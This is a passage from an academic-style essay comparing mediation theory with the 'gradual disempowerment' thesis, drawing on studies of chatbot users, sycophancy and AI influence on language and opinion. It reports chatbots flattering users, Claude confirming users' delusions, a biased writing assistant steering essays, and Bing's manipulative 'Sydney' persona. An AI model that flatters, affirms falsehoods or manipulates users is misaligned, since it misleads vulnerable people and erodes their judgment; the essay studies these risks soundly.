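Longo and Kudina disagree with several writers who think algorithms are replacing self-understanding. In a 2022 book on algorithms and subjectivity, Eran Fisher argued that algorithmic knowledge is meant to bypass people's own reflection and undermines their ability to examine themselves critically. Sibichan Joseph has written of a "collapse of introspection". Longo and Kudina object that Fisher treats people and algorithms as rivals in discovering who somebody already is. They think identity takes shape as people present themselves and others respond, so there is no settled identity for an algorithm to discover first. Chandler clearly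 did introspect, by reading a poor portrait and working out what was wrong with it.

This is a better answer to Fisher's picture of the self than to his worry. A person who reads a description, likes it and stops wondering has reflected less than before, whether identity is a hidden fact or something people make with others. Only evidence about what users do can show how often this happens.

The attack on the black box also goes a little too far, because some of what matters politically is hidden. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, tried the viral prompt and got warm praise for his inventiveness. When he read the few notes that ChatGPT had stored about him, he saw that the praise rested on little more than a list of his projects. He attributed the appeal of the praise to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept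 vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone as accurate portraits of themselves. A later profile, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025), included the average "depth" of one user's conversations (2.5). Nobody would guess from a friendly portrait that such a record existed. Longo and Kudina can accept this point, since they want audits of models and data alongside studies of use.

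### The charge of neglecting power

Other philosophers have complained that mediation theorists neglect power. David Kaplan warned in 2009 that they would remain naive about it unless they engaged with political economy and history. Feenberg, whom Verbeek had criticised, wanted them to study "humans" in the plural, because whole groups form around technologies. Mithun Bantwal Rao and three co-authors made a similar criticism in 2015, mainly about capitalism. For example, one can describe all four of Ihde's relations with a phone without asking who owns the network, who assembled the phone or who profits from the messages. Rosenberger accepts this limit and expects other theories to fill the gap.

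Longo and Kudina think critics are wrong to say that mediation theory still treats the user as a solitary individual. A woman alone with ChatGPT is using a model trained on the writing of countless other people, including their prejudices, and she interprets its answer with ideas from her upbringing. She may then post the answer on Reddit. As many people do this, they help set a standard for how to present oneself well, and that standard influences a student writing a personal statement who has never seen the posts. On this view, mediation theorists don't need to add politics as a separate "macro" level, because it is already present in each use.

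The reply improves on the study of single devices because it describes how private acts add up, as they did with ultrasound scans. Kulveit and colleagues also describe private choices that add up, but they expect people to lose influence as a result, while Longo and Kudina expect shared judgment to emerge. The process itself favours neither outcome, since a habit of accepting a chatbot's description could become a common standard as easily as a habit of arguing with it.

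Pointing out that private life has a public side does little to answer the critics, who wanted to know who has power over whom. Longo and Kudina treat the request for a description as something users do with the technology for their own reasons. But Chandler published his post in April 2025, the same month OpenAI was promoting that request. He may have thought of it himself, but many other users got the question from OpenAI, as well as the answer. At the end of that year the company added a ready-made summary, which OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* describes as optional and available only to users who keep the memory features on. Kaplan would presumably ask first what the company gains when people want to see themselves in its product.

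Another member of the school, Galit Wellner, takes the criticism more seriously. In Ihde's notation, the arrow runs from the person towards the world. In *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation* (2024), Wellner reverses the arrow for AI and replaces the world with the data the algorithm works on. Her formula for a social media newsfeed is I ← (algorithm–dataset). Her clearest case is a border gate with face recognition. The algorithm identifies a passive traveller, and if the gate stays shut she cannot pass, however she interprets it. Wellner wants regulation to ensure that people and AI systems cooperate and that AI does not dominate. So a mediation theorist can evidently describe an algorithm that acts on someone, and the picture of active interpretation will suit some systems better than others. It suits ChatGPT better than the border gate in at least one respect, since ChatGPT's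 users can reply.

### Users who simply agree

Nearly everyone quoted in the chapter thought about ChatGPT's output and then wrote about it. People who accept a description and close the app don't publish anything about it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion. A small set of published accounts can show that some users question what they read, but not that this is usual.

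Even among those who reacted publicly, many simply accepted the description. TechRadar quoted one Reddit user who called ChatGPT's answer the best thing anyone had ever said about them, and another who was crying and had "really needed to hear this". In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026), a doctor at the University of Melbourne, describes the summary he got at the end of 2025, which came with a pixel-art still life of a stethoscope, a hang drum and a mug of peppermint tea. It bothered him that he had accepted the summary "without question". His unease eventually led him to write the article, so he did reach the stage of friction, but some months later.

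Friction may also depend less on accuracy than on flattery. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people predictions about their own investing, supposedly from AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half of the participants got favourable predictions and half got unfavourable ones. Favourable AI predictions had a baseline validity rating of 5.1 on a seven-point scale, and participants who got unfavourable predictions gave ratings 1.19 points lower. Accuracy can't explain the gap, because the researchers had made up every prediction. They also found no evidence that more analytical thinkers were more sceptical. The predictions were about investing, so the result may not carry over completely to descriptions of someone's character. But if people mostly object to what they dislike, a kind description will meet little resistance, and ChatGPT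 described Chandler, Willison and Ambrogi very kindly.

Participants in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) rated personality profiles from a chatbot at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, no different from their ratings of a standard questionnaire. The profiles may well have been accurate, but because of the Barnum effect, these ratings are only weak evidence that they were.

Longo and Kudina could answer that people who agree with a chatbot's description are interpreting it too, since emotional uptake is one of the four movements. But then every user interprets, and the account no longer separates someone who weighed a description from someone who adopted it whole. Osler calls the risk of adopting it whole "narrative deference". Fisher feared this, so a reply to him needs a way to detect it.

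Published reflections are a poor tool for that, because people who never step back from their chatbot use can't report how it changed them. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which is about teenagers and companion chatbots, noticed only "after taking a step back" that the characters they played were affecting their behaviour and their view of their own personality. Mediation theorists could still look for such changes by asking users to describe themselves before reading ChatGPT's version and again a month later, then checking whose words they use the second time. Learning how often reliance does harm would take a larger study, such as Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million conversations.

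### Interpretation without influence

Even if most users question what they read, it doesn't follow that they influence the system. A long-serving prisoner may interpret the prison rules with subtlety but have no say in them.

Longo and Kudina claim that influence runs both ways, because the model adapts through retraining and feedback. OpenAI, for example, says it may use people's chats and saved memories to improve its models if they leave a particular setting on. But the company decides what counts as an improvement. Unlike a voter, who also has little influence but knows how her vote will be counted, a user has no practical way to find out whether her corrections made any difference.

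Users can also jointly cause an effect that none of them chose. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts by users of the companion service Character.AI, one user blamed a chatbot's domineering manner on "other people putting their craziest fantasies into the chats". This theory about the chatbot's training may be wrong, but if it is right, users together had shaped the chatbot's character, and this user had to put up with the result.

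People can even get better at interpreting a system while they lose control of it. In 2024, Willison could read ChatGPT's notes about him and delete any he didn't want. In 2025, OpenAI let the model draw on past chats more generally, and Willison complained that he had lost that control and didn't want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect his work. Users can still delete chats or switch the feature off, but he no longer had the list that had helped him see through ChatGPT's horoscope-like description of him. Osler retells a harsher hypothetical case from the philosopher Robert Clowes, in which a man with Alzheimer's disease relies on an app to remember his favourite places in New York. The company changes the free version and replaces his list with popular tourist spots. He can interpret the new list as he likes, but that doesn't bring back his own places.

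None of this is gradual disempowerment. OpenAI needs customers, who can complain or leave, so users keep some influence through their choices and through the company's dependence on them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when that dependence fades. The evidence in Longo and Kudina's chapter doesn't bear on that worry, because people could correct and compare their portraits just as actively in a society where nothing depended on them.

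Longo and Kudina want designers to cultivate "productive friction" through interfaces that make it easier to revise or contest what an AI system produces. The advice is sensible, but it fits poorly with their confidence in users. If people need an interface to prompt their objections, they depend on a company for the step that is supposed to show their independence. The company may not want to prompt objections if it finds that contented users come back more often.

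## A study of disempowerment in 1.5 million chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searches about 1.5 million chatbot conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that people were handing over their judgment. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain did the work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. A chatbot company has records of conversations in which people accept an answer and close the app, which those people rarely write about themselves. The other two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

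Kulveit and colleagues worried about humanity's influence over whole social systems. Sharma and colleagues study what they call situational disempowerment, which is smaller in scale and can happen to one person in one conversation. It has three forms. A person's beliefs about reality may be inaccurate, their value judgments may not reflect their own values, or their actions may not fit those values.

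They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a local forest. A chatbot might persuade her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, leaving her with false beliefs. Or she might know about the species and care about them, but absorb from the conversation, without noticing, the view that economic needs should come first. In that case, the value judgment isn't really hers. Or she might know the facts, still want to save the forest, and ask the chatbot to draft her public comment because she is short of time. If the draft misstates her position and she sends it anyway, only her action has gone wrong. A chatbot that pressured a supporter of the project into environmentalism would disempower her too.

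### Losses that don't count

Sharma and colleagues don't think someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars has lost any power if she owns a GPS device, because she still knows where she is and can get where she wants to go. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it. By this standard, an endoscopist who has become worse at spotting abnormalities loses little while a reliable AI is marking them on the screen, but a good deal when it is off. A mediation theorist might add that GPS changes the journey, since a driver who follows it experiences a city as a series of turns, though Sharma and colleagues could agree and still see no harm in that change.

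They don't object to deference as such either. Children defer to parents, and patients to doctors. They write that a doctor "mediates" both a patient's treatment options and her understanding of her own health. The doctor could therefore disempower her, but he does so only if he acts against what she considers her best interest.

The definition also leaves out power in the ordinary sense. A prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is situationally empowered, while a millionaire whose advisers deceive her is not. Someone could be fully empowered in this sense even if nothing in society depended on her. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

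### How software rated the conversations

A transcript rarely shows a person's deepest values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning features of a conversation that make disempowerment more likely. For beliefs, they looked for conversations in which the chatbot confirmed unfounded claims or failed to challenge them. For value judgments and actions, they looked for users who delegated moral verdicts or personal decisions to the chatbot.

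A small Claude model first screened out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as most coding help, which left 110,233 of 1,499,397. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on each of the three axes. It also rated four "amplifying factors": vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence and treating the AI as an authority. Finally, software grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

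The instructions for rating value judgments illustrate the levels with examples. The rating is "none" if a user asks what a good person does when a friend is in an abusive relationship, and works out an answer while the chatbot asks questions. It is "mild" if a user asks once whether it was wrong to ghost someone after three dates and gets a firm yes. It is "moderate" if a woman asks across eight messages whether she was wrong or selfish in an argument about her sister's wedding. It is "severe" if a user asks forty times whether they are a good person, or trusts the chatbot's judgment above their own.

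These ratings record who makes the judgment, which is easier to observe than authenticity. When a user states her own moral view and Claude merely agrees, the correct rating under the instructions is "none". But she may have picked up that view from Claude the month before, and the software would miss this because it analyzes only one conversation at a time.

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would meet it for every rating except "severe".

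### How common it was, and where

Anthropic published a summary of the study with approximate rates for each level.

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Delegated action is the most common kind at the lower levels, where a user might ask a chatbot what to text someone, and the rarest at the severe level, where a user lets it run their life. In the severe cases involving beliefs, the user typically supplied the theory, such as that relatives and intelligence agencies were spying on them. Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" but rarely made up the falsehood itself.

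Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. This assumes that the chatbot and its users are similar to Claude and its users, and the researchers expect rates to differ substantially between companies.

The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential on at least one axis, as did roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of use, the figure was below 1%. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, appeared in about 1 conversation in 300, and the software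 was more likely to flag vulnerable users' conversations.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and for actions in about 1 in 5,600, but found none for value judgments. They consider these figures a lower bound because someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

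### Rising rates and satisfied users

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers studied change over time using about 560,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10% of the rated conversations.

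A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, because rates also went up within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rate climbed over several months and did not jump when they came out. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have made fewer obvious mistakes, so that people sent in fewer complaints about them and personal conversations made up more of the sample. Sharma and colleagues can't say which explanation is right.

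A later Anthropic study suggests that the rate can also fall. It looked for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or give in to them, in requests for personal guidance from March and April 2026. Sycophancy was also the most common way that Claude risked distorting beliefs. Willison quotes the study's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic reports that, after changes to the training data, the rate in relationship guidance was half as high in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6.

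On all three axes, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Approval was below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, partly because regret was one of the signs used to identify such cases. Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations favorably.

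Approval matters because companies train their models on people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers roughly as human raters would, on 360 invented conversations designed to draw disempowering answers from a chatbot. Picking the answers it scored highest made little difference to how common disempowering answers were.

One of the invented users is a parent whose three-year-old is having a tantrum because the television is off. Two of the possible answers advise holding firm. One just gives instructions, and the researchers' grading software classed it as disempowering. The other adds that the parent knows the child best, and it passed. The preference model scored the instructions higher, and a parent with a screaming child might well prefer them too. Sharma and colleagues admit that their grader sometimes classed identical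 advice differently because of such phrases. They also allow that users' approval could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". The parent in this example does not seem to have lost anything by deferring.

### Whose values?

Beliefs, value judgments and actions correspond closely to what mediation theorists say technologies shape. Prenatal ultrasound, for example, affects how parents see the fetus, what they think they owe it and what they do. Anthropic also describes how the influence works much as Verbeek might. It stresses in its summary that Claude did not push people in a particular direction. Users asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and the disempowerment came from people "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude obliged.

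But Sharma and colleagues measure each kind of influence against a standard, whereas a mediation theorist can describe how a scan changes parents' sense of responsibility without calling the change a distortion. The standard for beliefs is fairly easy to defend, because whether endangered species live in the forest is a matter of fact. The standard for value judgments is much harder to defend, and this also affects the standard for actions, which depends on the person's values.

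The researchers define values as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, rather than passing preferences. They think each person must discover these for themselves, and cite the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who tried to help clients sense their own values again. The word "discover" suggests that the values already exist, but mediation theorists think the technologies people live with partly shape their values, so there may be no original set to find.

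Suppose the woman in the example loves forests because she grew up on nature films. She then spends a year talking to a chatbot about her children's rent and comes to care more about housing. Her new judgment is distorted by the standard of her old values but sound by the standard of her new ones. If we call the old values authentic, we seem to favour the films' influence over the chatbot's only because it came first.

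This problem is less serious over short periods. If she wants to save the forest and an hour later, without having changed her mind, sends a comment in favour of clearing it, the comment misrepresents her, however she came to love trees. Sharma and colleagues rated single conversations, and her present values are a reasonable standard for judging those. Gradual disempowerment could take decades, and by then her values may have changed too.

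### Regret, reflection and a taste for jazz

One solution could be to let people judge the influence afterwards. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives came back and wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". A mediation theorist can accept such regret as evidence, because it doesn't require a self untouched by technology. But it is unreliable. A man whose ex-girlfriend blocks him may decide that the message never sounded like him, though he might have been proud of it if she had replied warmly. Regret is also least likely when the influence has changed someone most deeply, and most of the users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them.

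Another test is whether a person would endorse the change on reflection, knowing how it came about. This at least detects changes that people accept only because they have never thought about them. If the woman learned that a property company had paid for the chatbot's enthusiasm about housing, she might return to her old view. But she has to reflect with the values she now has, so people who had come to accept their own loss of influence could reflect carefully and still approve of it.

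*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing humanlike AI, makes a similar point about consent. Someone who has gradually outsourced their judgment may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement, so their satisfaction doesn't prove that they are autonomous. The paper proposes looking instead at how people reach their decisions: whether they had real alternatives, whether their reasons were their own and whether they could have disagreed.

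Nora Ammann, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, applies this kind of test to values. Ammann's essay series, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, starts from the premise that human values are malleable. Ammann thinks it is unclear how to judge whether a change of values is good, because the change also alters the standard used to judge it. But one can still ask whether the change came about legitimately, much as one can ask whether a government came to power legitimately without first judging its policies.

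Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. The first falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he hears it. The second joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. The third has no interest in jazz until a recommendation system keeps suggesting videos about it. All three end up with the same taste, but the first change seems clearly legitimate, the second clearly illegitimate, and the third somewhere in between. Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

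This test suits mediation theory better than authenticity does, since it requires no original set of values. It also resembles the freedom that Verbeek thinks parents keep when they are offered a scan. The woman doesn't need a self free of all influence to notice that her views are shifting and stop, which answers a mediation theorist who may object that the self doing the directing is also partly a product of technology. The test also applies to a whole society. Losing the ability to change course would be a reason for alarm even if nobody could say which of people's values had been authentic.

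Ammann calls the proposal a starting point, and it has trouble with some cases. Parenthood changes what people value, and they can't stop halfway through, but few would call the change illegitimate. The test is also hard to apply to Claude's users, who freely asked for its verdicts. But some promised to stop asking for reassurance and then carried on, which suggests they had lost some ability to change course. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

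Ammann also warns that AI may prevent people from changing their values when they have good reason to, a danger that authenticity can hide. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant that remembered a user's values might be less likely to distort them. But if it kept reminding the woman how much she loves forests, it might hold her to a view she would otherwise have outgrown.

### Competing with people who use AI

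Sharma and colleagues connect private chats to the larger scenario through an intermediate stage. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they have to compete with AI systems that work on their own. Imagine two firms that write comments on building projects for their clients. One firm's staff study each site and write the comments themselves, while the other's sign whatever the AI drafts and get through ten times as many. The second firm is cheaper and wins the contracts. People still sign every document, but what they care about affects fewer and fewer of the comments. If this happened widely, and the work of such teams differed systematically from what people would have produced alone, important economic and cultural work would drift away from human values.

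This possibility complicates the idea of implicit alignment, the protection people get from being needed. In the intermediate stage, firms still need people, at least to sign things, but being needed protects people much less because workers no longer use their own judgment. Human influence could then shrink while employment stayed high, so job losses would be a late warning.

The study offers little direct evidence that this is happening. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships, where firms don't compete, and only about 1.2% in business and finance. That figure is low partly because the rating instructions exempt routine emails, code and other work where no values seem to be at stake. The researchers also looked only at consumer accounts. They showed that some people send an AI's words unchanged in their private lives, but not that people who do so at work drive out those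 who don't.

### What users say they have gained

Transcripts can't show how people feel about their chatbot use as a whole. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on video diaries and long interviews, held at home or at work, with 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025. Most of the researchers were at Google or the consultancy Gemic. Participants most commonly reported that AI made them feel more able to shape their own lives.

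People with the least stable lives gained the most. A New Yorker whom the researchers call Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She described her chatbot as her nutritionist, her adviser and her "big sister", and credited it with helping her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Sharma and colleagues' software would probably have flagged her as vulnerable and dependent, though she would say that she had never been so capable. Both judgments could be right, because she may have acted on her own values with the help of something she can no longer easily do without.

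Another participant said that AI had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and escape a religious cult. If so, a chatbot helped her do what Ammann's jazz lover in the cult could not. Others were less sure that they had gained. One woman got stuck revising work emails because she believed ChatGPT's writing must be better than her own. A man about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum told himself to do it in his head because he was "getting dumb".

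Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory or short-lived. They also chose people who already used AI daily, which would tend to leave out anyone who had tried it and given up. Wider surveys show more anxiety. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 56% feared cognitive dependency on AI, second only to the 64% who feared job losses. Heise's *AI Use* reports that 21.9% of the Claude users Anthropic interviewed in a separate project worried about a loss of human autonomy. Anthropic found that the same person often felt both hope and alarm, such as an Israeli lawyer who saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read unaided.

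*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of people who chatted with an AI companion called Day, comes closer to the language of mediation theory. It concludes that agency is "co-constructed" by the user and the AI and does not belong wholly to either. That fits what Angela and the worried lawyer describe, but the share of agency each party has can vary widely and can change over time.

Some of the people Beacock and colleagues interviewed had become better at dealing with institutions, such as a parent who learned enough about autism to question a child's clinicians. But they generally did not feel that AI gave them any more power over the labour market, the government or the technology itself. "I can't stop it," an actor and support worker in Berlin said of AI's effect on society. This combination resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The interviews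 can't show that anyone's share of influence has shrunk, because the researchers did not know how powerful these people had felt before they used AI.

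## AI-generated language and culture

Language is one of the easier places to look for AI's influence on a whole culture, because people pick up words from one another without deciding to, and researchers can count those words. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" unusually often. The word's spread in written English was weak evidence that people had adopted it, since anyone can paste a chatbot's sentence into an email. But someone who says "delve" in unrehearsed conversation probably has adopted it.

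### "Delve" in unscripted speech

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT favours. In a later, larger version of the study, they used software to select 824,634 English-language episodes that sounded spontaneous. For each favoured word, they built a "synthetic control" from words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, combined so that their use matched the favoured word's over time until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The synthetic control estimates how common the favoured word would have been without ChatGPT.

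Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above that estimate (95% confidence interval 22 to 63). The share was about 30% above the estimate in business and education podcasts, 9% above in a general sample and slightly below in sports. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common and 8 less. The researchers reran the analysis using each of 28 earlier months as the release date and found no comparable rise.

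Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. By then it was a well-known sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Yakura and his co-authors suspect that speakers didn't want to sound like a chatbot. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common.

Podcast hosts might have picked up "delve" from colleagues rather than from a chatbot, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 496 people. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that, unknown to them, favoured one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 of them had noticed anything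 odd about its vocabulary. The delay was short, and people copy human partners to a similar degree. But hundreds of millions of people talk to the same few AI models, far more than the few dozen a talkative friend influences.

A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), compared 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Twenty words associated with AI became moderately more common overall, while 87 of their synonyms showed no clear change. But six of the twenty became less common, and "delve" rose only from about three uses per million words to about four, which could be chance. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied nearly a third of the later words but only a fifth of the earlier ones, so part of the change may reflect who was talking. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open.

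The podcast studies matter, even though saying "meticulous" is harmless, because they suggest that people pick up habits from AI and carry them into conversations where no AI is present. To find out whether opinions can spread in the same way, researchers have observed people as they write.

### Suggested sentences and suggested opinions

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied people who wrote short essays on whether social media is good for society. An AI assistant that had been instructed to argue for one side offered to continue their sentences. The researchers analysed 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 other writers while replaying their sessions to them. Writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but saved only about 7.5% of their time, partly because they had to read its suggestions.

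Many writers asked themselves whether they agreed with the latest suggestion instead of working out what they thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said they would never have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant. Writers who disliked a suggestion sometimes argued against it, and so wrote about a topic the assistant had raised. Nearly all the writers felt in control because they could delete anything, but Bhat and colleagues point out that the writers couldn't choose which ideas they would see.

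That assistant ran on an old model and was deliberately biased, but Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) used an ordinary one in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some of them got automatic completions, which tended to suggest Western items such as pizza and Christmas. Indian and American texts scored 0.48 for similarity without AI and 0.54 with it, on a scale that runs up to 1. This is a small to moderate difference (Cohen's d = 0.44). Some of the Indians who had AI suggestions described their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might. The result is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treats thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them.

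How much writers adopt an AI's language seems to depend on the kind of help it gives. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with 47 people in which writers moved closer to the AI's wording and tone mainly when it gave them a complete answer. The effect was smaller when it offered a starting point for a creative task.

The most troubling results come from people who let AI write or revise for them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. About half of the 55 had it write much of the essay. Among these heavy users, the proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without a chatbot. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone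 else. But they had chosen to rely on the chatbot, so they may have cared less about the question from the start.

A second test avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021 and had three AI models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small revisions that went in many directions, whereas the models made larger ones that moved the essays in a common direction, towards a kind of essay no student had written. This happened even when the researchers asked only for better grammar. For example, where one student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", a model asked to correct the grammar added that the country would be ready once it could introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

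Each of these experiments covered a single writing session or revision. People can also turn against an AI habit once they recognise it, as they did with "delve", though an opinion may be harder to recognise than a word.

### Ideas that need people

Kulveit and colleagues think AI already guides what people create, but they are concerned mainly about a later stage. They treat ideas, customs and values as "cultural variants", which compete and spread somewhat like genes. Some, such as recipes and money, benefit the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now, both kinds have needed people to remember, practise and pass them on.

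This dependence has limited how harmful ideas could become, because a way of life that badly damages a community tends to disappear along with it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in nineteenth-century America and now have only a handful. If AI systems can make, spread and select ideas, an idea may no longer need human followers to survive. AI systems could go on recommending celibacy after the last Shaker had died. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that ideologies hostile to human beings could therefore last long enough to do far more damage. AI could also try out thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory before people had learned to resist the first.

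The old limit on harmful culture was loose, as Kulveit and his co-authors admit. A society can hurt many of its members and still survive, which is how foot-binding could cripple Chinese women for centuries. A more serious difficulty for the cultural argument is that a doctrine hurts nobody if only machines repeat it to one another. It becomes dangerous when it reaches people, or when the AI systems that act on it control something people need. The argument's worst outcomes therefore require AI to have gained power in the economy or the state.

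An early example is "Sydney", a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney was moody, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile or manipulative. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. A few lines of instructions can now bring out something like Sydney in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest that the pattern survives partly because machines reproduce it easily.

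People did much to spread Sydney, though, because they found it funny and alarming. Without them, it might never have been known outside Microsoft's logs. Companies now usually adjust their models to stop it from reappearing, much as "delve" disappeared from the output of OpenAI's newer models. Sydney shows that a pattern can persist partly in people and partly in machines, but it isn't an example of one escaping human control. Kulveit and his co-authors say that the actual harm was small.

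"Gradual Disempowerment" compares humanity's future under the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, with the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art, communities share their knowledge online, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. These cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, yet they are marginal within modern states. Human culture as a whole could similarly flourish while AI systems produce most of what people read, watch and hear.

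The comparison shows a weakness in studying people's relations with technology one at a time. A mediation theorist who visited a beadworker with an online shop might find that the internet had enriched her craft and brought her new friends. But studying her relation to the shop would not show how little say her people have in the country around them. The comparison fits the outcome of gradual disempowerment better than its cause. Governments took Indigenous land by force and sent children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. Gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to cause it deliberately.

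### Mediating and replacing

The two accounts come closest to each other in the short passage where Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI, which could replace human thought in culture, with tools such as the printing press and the video camera, which only mediated human participation. The contrast makes it sound as if a technology no longer mediates once it replaces human thought.

But in the next sentence, "Gradual Disempowerment" describes the change it warns of as a move to "AI-mediated culture". It later describes people whose understanding of the world is "largely mediated by large networks of AI systems". Mediation therefore occurs on both sides of the paper's distinction, and a mediation theorist has no reason to object to the word. The paper expects a change in whether culture needs people.

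Kulveit and his co-authors concede in a footnote that culture shapes what people want. This is even closer to Verbeek, since it resembles co-constitution with culture in place of technology. They fall back on welfare as a standard, which is enough for the argument about hosts, because whether a community feeds its members and raises children isn't a matter of taste. But this basic standard gives no reason to object to a comfortable life among machine-made stories. They call such an outcome "not obviously bad", but object that people would be far less able to steer their culture.

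Replacement may not be new. The printing press replaced scribes, some of whom presumably found other work with books. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed had partly shifted from thinking up ideas to judging them. In the milder scenario, human artists become directors of AI-driven projects. In each case, a person loses one role and takes on another, with a new relation to the technology. Mediation theory is good at describing what the new role is like, including how a writer can feel in charge while somebody else's software selects the topics.

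Mediation theory is less useful for judging whether anyone depends on the new role. A proofreader can delay a book, and readers can refuse to buy it. If AI systems made and chose stories without needing an audience's money or attention, the audience could still enjoy them but would no longer influence which stories came next.

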